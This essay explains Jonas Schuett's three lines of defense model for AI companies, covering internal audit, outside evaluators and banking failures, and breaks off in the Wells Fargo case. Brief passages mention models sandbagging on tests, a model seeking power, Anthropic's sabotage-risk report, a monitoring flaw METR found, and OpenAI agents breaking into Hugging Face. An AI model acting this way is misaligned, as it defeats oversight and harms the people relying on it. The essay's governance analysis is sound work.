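# Three lines of defense against risks from AI: Jonas Schuett's corporate governance model

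## The three lines and who would fill them in an AI company

The three lines of defense (3LoD) model divides up risk management inside a company. The managers who run the business are responsible for the risks they create, supporting functions help and challenge them, and internal auditors check the work of both and report to the board of directors. The model is common in banking and many other industries. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, applied it to companies that develop AI. He began by asking who in such a company is responsible for managing the risks. He wrote that the answer is not always clear, since it could be the researchers and engineers, the legal and compliance department, or the governance team.

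Schuett posted a preprint, *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), in December 2022. The journal *AI & Society* accepted a revised version, Schuett (2023), on 31 October 2023 and printed it in volume 40, in 2025. What he wrote about particular companies therefore describes 2022 or 2023, not 2025. In both versions, he asks how organizations that develop and deploy AI systems could implement the model, and to what extent this would help to reduce risks from AI. The accounting firm PwC had already proposed the model in a short section of a blog post, and a playbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had suggested using it, or something like it, without specifying how.

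Schuett focused on research labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind and large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, leaving out chip makers and universities. He dealt with who in a company should identify and assess risks, but not how they should do it. He wanted to prevent harm to society. Lawsuits and bad press, which take up most of a corporate risk department's time, mattered to him only where avoiding them also protects other people.

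### The model as internal auditors define it

Schuett mainly uses the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published in 2020. In that version, the IIA dropped "of defense" from the name and called it the Three Lines Model. The IIA said in its announcement (2020) that it made the change because decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defending against losses. Schuett kept the older name.

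The 2020 model has four actors. The governing body, usually a board of directors, is accountable to stakeholders for overseeing the organization. Management pursues the organization's objectives, which includes managing risk. Internal audit gives the board independent assurance, meaning an evidence-based statement about whether risk management works. External assurance providers, such as outside auditors, provide additional assurance.

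Management covers the first two lines, and internal audit is the third. The first line provides products and services to clients and manages the risks that come with them. The second line provides expertise and support on risk, and monitors and challenges the first line's work.

The board delegates responsibility and resources to management and oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit both report to the board, and they coordinate with each other to avoid duplicating work or leaving gaps.

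The IIA treats the lines as roles rather than organizational units, and all of them operate at the same time. A single team or person can hold both first-line and second-line roles. The second line is never fully independent of management, even when its head reports directly to the board, because its support and challenge feed into management's decisions.

The IIA has concrete rules to protect internal audit's independence. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, meets with them without managers present, and approves the audit plan. Internal auditors make no management decisions and do not give assurance on activities they run or have recently run.

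### Where the model came from

Nobody knows who invented the three lines model. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its origins opaque, and Schuett repeats theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. The compliance consultant Donna Turner (2022), in *Three lines of defence*, rejects the military and sporting theories but offers no alternative. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, suggested a similar approach in 1999. The first explicit mention probably dates from 2003, either in a report by the UK's Financial Services Authority (FSA) or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. Turner quotes the FSA as reporting that a number of firms had already adopted the approach, so companies seem to have used it before any regulator asked them to. The IIA formally set out the model in a 2013 position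 paper.

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the model popular. Failures of risk management had helped cause the crisis, and regulators responded by paying more attention to chief risk officers and board risk committees, and by recommending the three lines. For *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, Zhivitskaya (2015) drew on interviews and weeks of observation at financial institutions in London. She found that by then firms there commonly used the three lines to organize risk oversight, though she described the framework as idealized.

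### Schuett's organization chart

Schuett turned the IIA's abstract roles into a sample organization chart for an AI company, with job titles.

In the first line, responsibility is spread across several levels of management. At a large technology company, the lowest level is the manager of an individual AI product or, if the AI is only one part of a product, whoever leads the development of that part. Schuett's example of the latter is the research lead for WaveNet, a speech system inside Google Assistant. At a research lab, the lowest level is the research leads, the senior researchers in charge of individual projects. Above them are managers of broader areas, such as gaming or reinforcement learning, and at the top is one executive, such as the chief technology officer for products or the chief scientific officer for research. Schuett advises against splitting this top responsibility between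 two or more executives, because that can dilute it.

These people identify risks, using incident databases or lists of known risk types, and estimate how likely and how severe each one is, typically by testing what the model can do. They then reduce the risks, for example by training the model further, tightening security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or letting outsiders use it only through a controlled interface. They are also responsible for complying with the law and for keeping the board informed about all of this in a continuing dialogue.

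The second line consists mainly of a risk management team under a chief risk officer (CRO) and a legal and compliance team under a chief compliance or chief legal officer. These teams draft policies and templates, train staff, and advise researchers on questions they cannot answer alone. They also measure how well the first line manages risk, using indicators such as the number of incidents or the share of staff trained on a given matter. Schuett makes the CRO the single point of accountability for the process by which the company keeps track of research risks. The chief scientific officer, who heads the first line, is accountable for the risks themselves.

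Legal staff can be first or second line depending on their responsibilities, not their job title, which fits the IIA's point that the lines are roles. They are second line if they only support the first line, for example by writing legal opinions, and have no power to decide, but first line if they are responsible for ensuring that the company complies.

The third line is internal audit, led by a chief audit executive (CAE). In corporate governance, internal audit is a specific unit that evaluates the company's risk management, control and governance processes. It is organizationally independent of senior management and reports to the board, typically to the board's audit committee. People in AI often use the term more broadly, for any audit that a company carries out on itself. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024), a later paper on the third line alone,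 distinguishes the two meanings. A team of engineers that examines its own company's model for bias is internal audit only in the broader sense.

Internal auditors can interview research leads, attend development meetings, commission outside audits, or bring in a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. They can review the company's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Schuett also suggests they assess how well the company has implemented the three lines. An ethics board could take on third-line duties too, typically alongside internal audit, and he names Microsoft's Aether Committee and Meta's Oversight Board as candidates. Such a board would have to be part of the organization but independent of management.

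The chief risk officer (CRO) and the chief audit executive (CAE) both report to the board, but Schuett's later paper explains that they report different things. The CRO reports on the current level of risk and on what risk management has achieved. The CAE tells the board how far it can trust those reports, and might warn, for example, that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed". The CRO reports to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, while the CAE reports to the audit committee, whose members are mainly non-executive directors. These directors work part-time and depend on what the executives choose to tell them, so Schuett thinks they need an ally inside the company who does not work for the executives.

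How much of this a company would have to build depends on the teams it already has. Schuett found that most large technology companies had a risk management team and an internal audit team, but these teams mostly dealt with business risks and often neglected the risks that AI poses to society. He advises such companies to expand the existing teams' responsibilities. He argues that a separate risk team for AI would spread responsibility too thinly, and that a sub-team or a few auditors who specialize in AI would be enough for internal audit. Research labs usually had neither team, so they would have to create an internal audit function or assign the task to at least one person.

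Schuett reuses the two slogans in the later paper with a different meaning, which may mislead readers who see them there first. There, they refer to training professional auditors in AI and training AI governance experts in auditing, two ways to staff an audit team when hardly anyone knows both fields. He recommends a mix of both.

### Where safety teams belong

Outsiders would probably name technical safety teams first if asked who manages risk at an AI company. These teams study how models fail and how to make them behave as intended. Schuett lists them, along with ethics, policy and governance teams, among those that could take on second-line responsibilities. But he writes that these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and that a company would have to prepare them for the role, for example with workshops. He concludes that companies "should arguably avoid assigning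 second line responsibilities to them".

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) would let companies put technical safety teams in the second line, which Schuett had advised against, and they give no reason for it. Their influential *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, written at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's voluntary framework to developers of the largest models. They suggest that companies consider the three lines, citing Schuett's preprint. Their first line is the research team under a head of research. Their second is the risk management team under a CRO, and it can also include legal and compliance staff, the security team and the technical safety team. Their third is internal audit, which can also include the ethics board.

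Schuett's sentence of advice is the same in the preprint and the 2023 journal article, so a change between versions does not explain why the Berkeley group differs from him. The journal version does add the evaluation of dangerous capabilities to the examples of technical expertise that the second line might supply. It also names OpenAI's Preparedness team, then new, as a notable exception to the rule that research labs have no dedicated risk management team. Preparedness dealt with catastrophic risks from the most capable models, which is close to what many people would call technical safety work. In the later paper, Schuett is less impressed and notes that the team covered only catastrophic risks rather than all of the company's risks. The journal version's sample chart gives "Head of Alignment" as its example of a research lead. Since his text places research leads in the first line, at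 least some safety research seems to belong there.

Schuett's position is less clear-cut than the one sentence suggests, and the Berkeley placement contradicts it less than it first appears. His reason is how these teams see themselves, which can change. What a given team does is probably a more useful test. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests reduces a risk in a product, which Schuett lists as first-line work. Researchers are doing second-line work when they test a model that other people built and can tell those people that their safeguards are too weak. A team that does both is challenging its own safeguards. The IIA allows first-line and second-line roles to blend, but the challenge is likely to be weaker when they do. Under either reading, a company that assigns its whole safety team to one line has not yet decided who checks whose work.

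Barrett and colleagues also write in the Berkeley text that the CAE is often part of the board's audit committee. This is hard to reconcile with the IIA's account, in which the board oversees internal audit and hires and fires its head. A CAE with a seat on the committee would help supervise their own work. In Schuett's chart, the CAE reports to the committee.

### A hypothetical test before release

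To see how the lines would work together, suppose a research lab is about to release a model. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards before release if the model can break into well-defended computer networks, and it sets the limit at 10 successes in a series of simulated break-ins.

In the first line, the research lead's team runs the test, and the model completes 6 of the 40 tasks. The chief scientific officer, who owns the risk, proposes releasing the model, and management includes the proposal in its regular report to the board.

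The second line, which helped write the test procedure, now questions the result. The risk team notices that the model had one attempt at each task, while a real attacker could try many times. The research team repeats the test with ten attempts per task, and the number of successes rises to 9. Legal staff write an opinion on whether the company must report the result to a regulator. They are second line here because they only advise. The CRO then tells the chief executive and the board's risk committee that the model is still within the limit, but by only one task.

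Internal audit would normally assess whether the board can trust the test, rather than run it again. Schuett's paper on internal audit suggests several ways to do this. A company may fail to test for some capability, so auditors can examine how it chose its tests and ask industry bodies which ones other developers run. Lab results may reveal little about behavior in the real world, so auditors can try to predict later results from an early set to learn how far the findings carry over. The people who run a test have often built the model and want to release it, so auditors can sit in on the discussion of the results and dispute convenient readings. Finally, most tests record only what a model does, so the results would be misleading if a model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could check for that themselves.

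Suppose the auditors find in the records that the series originally had 45 tasks, and that the research team removed five as faulty after the model had solved them. Only two of the five were faulty. Restoring the other three would bring the number solved to 12, which is over the limit.

The CAE tells management and also takes the finding to the audit committee, without going through the CRO or the chief executive. The board has the CRO's report that the model is just within the limit and the CAE's report that the count behind that conclusion is wrong. Internal audit cannot block the release, because that would be a management decision and would compromise its independence. The board can press management to restore the three tasks and add the safeguards, and it can replace the chief executive if management refuses.

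A small lab with few specialists might well ask internal audit to help design the test. Under the IIA's rules, internal audit could not then give assurance on the result, and the board would have to get that assurance from a qualified third party.

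## The theoretical case for the model and for internal audit

The case for using the three lines at AI companies rests on reasoning rather than measured results. Schuett wrote in his journal article that, without robust evidence, his discussion "remains theoretical" and often relies on what seems plausible. He argues that the model would close gaps between teams, expose practices that do not work, and give the board information that does not come from the executives it oversees. He raises objections to each argument, and his replies vary widely in strength.

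### Gaps between teams

A gap in risk coverage is a risk that nobody at the company is managing properly. A risk may be so diffuse that it falls to no team, or two teams may each believe that the other is handling it. Sometimes the person in charge lacks the time or the expertise. The company may then judge the total risk of a system acceptable when it is not, and release the system without enough safeguards. The three lines model would give each risk an owner and have internal audit look for risks that everyone else has missed.

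Schuett finds it plausible that such gaps contributed to at least some of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. The database has numerous entries, including some rated moderate or severe, which he cites against the objection that the gaps are rare or concern only minor risks. He admits that the link between gaps and incidents is speculative because there is no public data on it.

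Schuett also considers the objection that finding gaps depends more on able and willing people than on the model, and replies that a company needs both. This seems too strong. A small lab could keep a list of risks with one name beside each, which would deal with most cases of unclear responsibility without any lines of defense. But the lab would still lack someone whose job is to ask what is missing from the list. So the argument supports internal audit more than the whole model.

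### Practices that work only on paper

A company can assign an owner to every risk and still manage risks badly. In Schuett's examples, a company relies on a single list of risk types to find a wide range of risks, or fails to consider that someone might steal an unreleased model. Risk managers may judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, and a person filling in a risk register may enter information on the wrong line. Internal auditors would look for such faults and report them to the board.

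Companies might object that they already take great care when the stakes are high, for example by assessing their most advanced models extensively before release. Schuett accepts this for obvious cases but would not rely on it in general. He cites a 2023 post in which Anthropic described difficulties in evaluating its own models. Companies might also object that some of their staff already do what internal auditors do. Schuett replies that, to the best of his knowledge, these people are not independent of management, and their main job is not to check whether risk management works.

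Schuett considers this one of the best arguments for the model, and it is probably the strongest of the three, because it relies only on the premise that complicated procedures contain errors their designers overlook. He says the number of these errors auditors would find depends mainly on their ability and willingness to look.

### A board that depends on its executives

In his later paper on internal audit, Schuett describes the board's position as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and may have different interests. The board is the principal because it is legally responsible for overseeing risk. The executives are the agents. They run the activities that create and reduce risk, and they might tell the board only what they think it wants to hear, so Schuett wants internal audit to be the board's ally. The board's knowledge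 matters because it has powers that hardly anyone else has, such as replacing a chief executive who repeatedly puts profit before safety or blocking a partnership with the military.

Schuett's cautionary example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days after staff protests and a public outcry, and several directors had to resign. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information and lied to them. Schuett warns that many details were not public and that it is hard to tell "what, if anything" an internal audit function would have changed. He uses the case only to show that it can be extremely consequential when executives know much more than their board.

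The case also suggests a limit that Schuett does not discuss. OpenAI's directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive and did so, but they could not make the dismissal last. More information alone would not have changed that. An auditor's documented findings might have helped them explain the dismissal to the staff, though this is a guess.

Another objection is that people in other industries often complain that internal auditors step in too late or side with the managers they are supposed to check. Schuett replies that these problems depend on how a company sets up internal audit and whom it hires, and are not inherent in the function. That may be true, but it weakens his recommendation, because if the benefit depends mostly on the setup, advising a company to adopt the model is of little use until someone specifies the setup.

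Schuett also lists four side benefits and is doubtful about most of them. The model can prevent duplicated work, but he thinks this benefit is overstated for anyone who mainly wants to reduce risk, since too much coverage of a catastrophic risk is better than too little. Regulators and courts might see the company as more responsible, but most other people, including most employees, do not know the model. He expects little effect on hiring. He saw no meaningful reduction in borrowing costs for research labs in 2023 but expected this to change as they became more profitable and took on more debt.

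### What internal audit would add

Schuett first posted the paper on internal audit as a preprint in 2023 and later published it in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He would have the auditors check the company's tests of its models, as in the hypothetical release above, and they could also examine its security. Schuett cites a report by the research organization RAND suggesting that the companies could not defend themselves against the most advanced attackers, and proposes that internal audit hire a red team to test the companies' defenses.

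Internal audit could also verify that the company follows its safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pause development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. They might comply only superficially, and auditors who follow the process from inside have some chance of noticing.

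Finally, internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers, though Schuett notes that this is not a typical role for it. He imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which is independent of the research lead's superiors and can take the matter to the board. Because the auditors are part of the company, the engineer would not have to disclose secrets to outsiders, which matters if the information is dangerous.

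### Three limits, and whether the replies meet them

Schuett concedes that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before it released GPT-4 in 2023. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of OpenAI's methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. He argues that such a delay would be good for society and perhaps for the company, since rushed releases are expensive. Alphabet, for example, lost $100 billion in market value, or 9%, after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

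This reply is only partly convincing. Bard's mistakes embarrassed Google in front of investors, so Google had its own reasons to prevent them. The risks that concern Schuett fall mostly on other people, so a company that delays bears the cost while others get much of the benefit. He seems to recognize this, because he adds that society should not rely on voluntary adoption and will eventually need regulation, which might require companies to have internal audit.

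Senior managers can also capture internal audit by influencing the auditors informally, even if the auditors report to the board on paper. Schuett responds that outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards are an important complement. This is sensible, but it concedes that internal audit may not end the board's dependence on executives for information, as it is meant to. If executives can influence the auditors, the board needs another source to find that out.

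The benefits also depend on people who are scarce. Schuett suggests training people from both fields, as described above, and letting AI tools help the auditors. But he also acknowledges that no internal audit methodology for frontier AI exists yet and that any such methodology might quickly become outdated, so these measures would not solve the whole problem. Of the three limits, this one looks the hardest to remove by design, because a company cannot create experienced auditors by rewriting its charter, as it could a reporting line.

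Schuett is probably right that the limits of internal audit do not outweigh its benefits. But those limits suggest that the benefits could be small at a company with a weak board or inexperienced auditors.

### How a company could set it up

Schuett left open how a company should set up internal audit and what the auditors would do from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) divide that question into four choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, written for the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a London organization.

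The company must decide what to audit. A model-level audit examines what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. This gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it is expensive, delays releases, and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. A system-level audit examines what surrounds the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. It can show whether the company would detect an attack on the safeguards, but not how often such attacks succeed. A governance-level audit examines who makes decisions and with what information. It is the cheapest and its findings last longest, but they may not reflect the technical reality. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but had not patched a known vulnerability that attackers then exploited.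 Auditing all three levels gives the most durable assurance but is also the most expensive option.

A company can staff internal audit with its own employees or outsource it. In-house auditors know the company and can review sensitive material without it leaving the building, but outsiders may feel that the company is judging itself. Recruiting auditors from the safety teams would bring in technical knowledge, but they might audit controls they had recently helped design unless the company imposed a waiting period. Outsourcing the whole function is quick and looks more independent. The British bank Monzo began this way in 2018 and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024. For a frontier AI company, however, full outsourcing means sharing more secrets than the other options would, with auditors who know less about how the company works.

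Gomez and colleagues favor co-sourcing, in which a CAE on the company's own staff is responsible for the audit plan and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The CAE provides continuity and knowledge of the company, while the specialists provide skills and some visible independence. The most sensitive evidence can stay with the internal auditors, or even with the CAE alone. The company can also change the mix of specialists as its models become more capable. However, co-sourcing requires more coordination and can leave people unsure who is responsible for a finding.

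Their example of such restricted access is a review by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage its work. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, and did not directly inspect most of the sensitive evidence. Restricting access protects secrets but limits what the specialists can vouch for. If only the CAE sees the evidence, the outsiders add much less independence than they were supposed to.

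The third choice is how often to audit. Companies in other industries typically review high-risk areas once a year. According to the figures Gomez and colleagues use, major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual audits for governance and stable systems, and audit the fastest-changing areas more often after an incident or an unexpected jump in capabilities. A rapid review outside the plan takes six to eight weeks. Automated monitoring could cover some systems continuously, but someone would then have to audit the monitoring. More frequent audits take more time from the safety and engineering staff whom the auditors question.

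The last choice is how much the auditors may see. Organization charts and board minutes carry little security risk but show only what the company intends. Written procedures show how controls should work, and interviews and incident records show whether people follow them. Model weights, logs and test results give the best evidence about the models, but a leak could be catastrophic. The paper therefore suggests secure rooms, tiered access and time limits, and cites OpenAI's decision to give the evaluator Apollo Research limited access to the written reasoning of two models. If the company withholds what the auditors need, the auditors should say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

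Gomez and colleagues' ratings of these options are judgments based on auditing standards and practice elsewhere, not on measurements of AI companies. The preference for co-sourcing seems reasonable, mainly because co-sourcing does not force a company to choose between secrecy and expertise for every audit. But it requires the company to find a CAE who can supervise specialists in a field with hardly any experienced auditors.

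### What outsiders can do

Some of the strongest arguments for outside scrutiny come from papers that Schuett helped write. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025), on which he is the last-named author, proposes that an independent party check whether a company follows its own framework. The reviewers would not assess whether the framework is good enough.

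Outsiders are more likely to believe an independent reviewer than a company's employees. The public, governments and competitors could learn from a review whether the company keeps its promises. Some companies define acceptable risk partly by what their rivals have released, so evidence that a rival is being careful could reduce the pressure to rush. Research in other fields also suggests that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not reported to senior management.

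Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) go further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want outsiders to examine the whole company, with deep access to non-public information. Schuett is again a co-author, under the name he now uses, Jonas Freund. His GovAI staff profile, *Jonas Freund*, lists the three lines article among his publications.

Brundage and colleagues argue that staff who assess their own company may not understand all the risks, and that a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. The company also wants to release its products, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Outside auditors bring a fresh view and do not share the company's interest in the release. They can also compare companies and carry good practices from one to another, which a company's own auditors cannot do. Tests by government institutes in the UK and the US have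 found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

An outside audit deserves more confidence when the auditors have more access. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one system and accept much of what the company tells them without checking it. They put METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report at this level, and very loosely estimate the cost of such an audit at $300,000 to $600,000. At the second level, auditors work for months, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests, so they can find differences between policy and practice. At the third, they have access to everything for years, and at the fourth, they should be able to detect even deliberate deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels was feasible yet in January 2026.

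Outside auditors have weaknesses too. Homewood and colleagues warn that auditors may review large clients too favorably in order to keep them. Brundage and colleagues name Enron and Wirecard as catastrophic failures of financial auditing, and would require someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the two highest levels. Expertise is also scarce. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance but know little about frontier AI, while evaluators such as METR know frontier AI but little about checking compliance, so Homewood and colleagues suggest combining them. Employees may also withhold information from auditors because they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement.

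### Why Schuett wants both

Schuett answers the objection that outside auditors could inform the board just as well by giving three reasons why they cannot replace internal audit. Outside auditors may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive material such as ongoing research, and their audits are typically snapshots. Internal auditors are there all year, so they can learn of an unreleased model that isn't mentioned in any outside auditor's contract and check months later whether the company has made a promised repair. But their pay and careers depend on the company, and the public has little reason to take their word. Schuett treats the two kinds of auditor as complements because the strengths of each roughly make up for the weaknesses of the other.

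If several assurance providers work separately, the board may receive more reports than it can absorb and still miss an important risk. Corporate governance addresses this through combined assurance, in which someone, usually internal audit, coordinates the providers and looks for gaps in their coverage. Schuett recommends that the providers use the same terms and thresholds, share information, and submit joint reports where appropriate. Otherwise the board might believe that the safety framework is effective without knowing that the company has not implemented parts of it.

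But newer arrangements weaken his three reasons. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), whose authors again include Schuett (as Freund), recommends giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, usually in the company's offices. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system with which Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. It said this flaw would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved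 or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such evaluators. If the evaluators stay continuously and publish at least quarterly, as Charnock and colleagues recommend, they will have much of the context that Schuett thought outsiders lacked, and their work will no longer be limited to a single point in time. Their access would still depend on terms negotiated with the company, and the paper mentions contract clauses that would let a company withdraw before publication. They would also start with a few areas, mainly how the company controls its own AI agents and whether its models behave as intended. An internal audit function would cover the rest of the company's risk management, and the board could have it check whether management had fixed the problems the evaluators found.

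## Surveys, statistical studies and failures in other industries

Although banks have used the three lines model for more than twenty years, there is little evidence that it reduces risk. Schuett wrote in 2023 that there did not seem to be any high-quality study of whether the model reduces risks to an acceptable level, keeps the board aware of them, or helps companies comply with risk rules. Researchers have counted the companies that use the model and measured some effects of internal audit. Most of the other evidence comes from banks that failed despite having three lines.

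### How many companies use the model

Schuett takes his adoption figures from two surveys. Huibers (2015) drew on answers from 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries and reported that 75% said their organization followed the model as the IIA had set it out. The 75% excludes respondents who did not know the model, so the share among all respondents was probably lower. Bantleon, d'Arcy and colleagues (2020), in *Coordination challenges in implementing the three lines of defense model*, surveyed 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. They found that 88% said they had implemented the model, including 96% of those at financial institutions.

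Schuett concludes that most listed companies have implemented the model, but the surveys do not quite show that. Both asked internal auditors, so the figures cover only companies that already had a third line. The respondents also had some stake in the answer, since internal auditors fill the model's third line and the IIA, which represents their profession, publishes the model. *Who Owns Risk?* (Sobel, 2015) describes the 2015 survey, which followed two that the IIA's research foundation ran in 2006 and 2010.

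Even a perfect count of the companies that use the model would be weak evidence that it works. A bank may adopt the three lines mainly to satisfy its supervisor, and companies may keep the model because they already have it, as Schuett notes. Companies that say they use the model can also have very different arrangements. Bantleon and colleagues found that the extent of coordination problems varied greatly. Near-universal adoption among banks also makes the model harder to study, since there are hardly any banks without it for comparison.

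### What the statistical studies measured

The study closest to a controlled comparison covers only internal audit. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are Internal Audits Associated with Reductions in Perceived Risk?*, studied 37 multinational companies in Germany. They matched internally audited business units with unaudited units of the same company and compared how the units' managers rated changes in risk and performance. Managers of audited units perceived a larger decline in risk and improvement in performance. Because the matched units belong to the same company, a recession or a new chief executive cannot easily explain the difference.

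The study's main weakness is that it measures the outcome by a manager's opinion. A manager who has spent weeks answering auditors' questions may feel safer whether or not anything has changed, while a good audit might uncover dangers and make the unit look riskier. Auditors also tend to pick units where risk is high and might have fallen anyway. Matching reduces that problem but probably does not remove it. All the companies had internal audit, so the study cannot show what happens when a company introduces it, let alone all three lines.

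Carcello and colleagues also found larger reductions in risk at companies whose internal audit function had undergone a quality review and served as a training ground for future managers. The training result is a little surprising, because an auditor who hopes for a management job has a reason to be lenient with future colleagues.

In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) studied misconduct, which is a more objective outcome than managers' impressions. Ege combined several aspects of internal audit quality into one measure and found that management misconduct was less likely where the measure was higher, even after controlling for the quality of the board, the audit committee and the external auditor. This is directly relevant to Schuett's argument, because he wants internal audit to help the board oversee executives. But honest executives may also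 be the ones who pay for good auditors, in which case the auditors' work would explain less of the difference in misconduct.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. Steinbart and colleagues (2012), for example, found that internal audits of information technology can improve information security. Schuett has a similar job in mind for auditors at AI companies, who would check whether attackers could steal a model.

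Only one study in Schuett's review looks at the first two lines. Torben Juul Andersen and colleagues (2022) used survey data from companies among the 500 largest in Denmark. Schuett reports that those that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely also performed better financially. Andersen's university, Copenhagen Business School, reports in its summary *Risky Business* (2022) that companies did significantly better if they combined formal risk frameworks with strategic planning and let local units respond to surprises than if they only adopted the frameworks. The school warns that formal controls alone give a false sense of security.

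Financial performance is a poor substitute for what Schuett wants to know, since the three lines could help shareholders without protecting anyone else.

More recent work by the profession does not necessarily come closer to showing whether the model makes a company safer. The Internal Audit Foundation's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy between Internal Audit and Risk Management* (2026) announces a survey-based report on how changes in risk management affect roles and boundaries. How well auditors and risk managers cooperate matters, but it is a separate question from safety.

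### Banks that failed with three lines

Critics of the model argue mostly from individual cases. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015), published by the Bank for International Settlements, traces banking scandals to four weaknesses.

First-line managers are supposed to control risk, but banks paid them mainly for making money. The Swiss bank UBS built up large positions in US mortgage securities before the financial crisis, and its general reports concealed the true exposure from top management. Arndorfer and Minto suggest keeping bonuses small and paying none until the employee has met a control objective.

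The functions that should have corrected this have weaknesses too. Second-line staff often lack independence because, although they formally report to the board, they deal with senior managers every day and may gradually adopt the views of the people they are meant to challenge. They may also lack the necessary skills, partly because the business side pays better. At the French bank Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorized positions for more than a year. Control departments noticed irregularities and made multiple inquiries, but Kerviel lied to them and nobody challenged him firmly enough.

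Internal auditors may misjudge which areas are risky and audit the wrong ones. UBS's auditors examined the right trading desk and found weaknesses in its controls, but they took months to finalize the report, and the delay proved critical.

In two of these examples, at Société Générale and in the UBS audit, the right people noticed something but did too little or acted too late. Schuett's first argument for the model is that it closes gaps where nobody is looking for risks, so that argument doesn't cover these two failures.

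Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) report a broader criticism, that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A trader may count on the risk team to catch mistakes, and the risk team may count on the auditors. If so, the model creates some of the gaps it should close. A British parliamentary inquiry into banking standards similarly found in 2013 that the model appeared to have promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security", as quoted in Rhizome's *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?* Zhivitskaya's 2015 study adds that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. Schuett takes these criticisms seriously but does not think they put the whole model in question.

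Defenders of the model usually blame its failures on poor implementation. In *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, a senior risk manager at a large US bank estimates that the industry is about 80% of the way to a mature model, up from 30% three or four years earlier. Many banks, including HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander, have revised their versions, for example by adding intermediate lines of control. The standards body FMSB is less sure what is to blame. Its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) reports that problems kept occurring and that people periodically saw the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both.

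The defenders could be right, but their reply can't be tested if people decide only after a failure whether the implementation was good. To test it, researchers would have to define good implementation, rate companies on it, and then see which ones later get into trouble. Ege's study does something like this for the third line. Doing it for all three would be slow, because large failures are rare and companies hide small ones. Also, if large banks with big budgets and strict supervisors still struggle to implement the model after twenty years, that difficulty is a drawback of the model, and a company choosing it should expect to face it too.

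### The auditors at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo is a useful case because it had much of what the model prescribes. Under pressure to meet unreasonable sales goals, thousands of its employees opened millions of unauthorized accounts, moved customers' money without their consent, or falsified their personal information. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, later brought charges against several executives, including the chief auditor, David Julian, and Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the retail business.

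The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) describes a bank with three lines and a chief auditor, Julian, who reported to the chair of the board's audit committee. Sales misconduct was known inside the bank. In 2013, the head of corporate investigations told the audit department that it was his number one concern. That August, a presentation to a committee on which Julian sat showed cases in every region of the retail business. The *Los Angeles Times* published two articles about the misconduct later that year, and after the first, Julian raised it as a risk with the bank's top risk management committee. From January 2014 through 2016, that committee's quarterly reports almost always ranked it among the bank's five highest risks.

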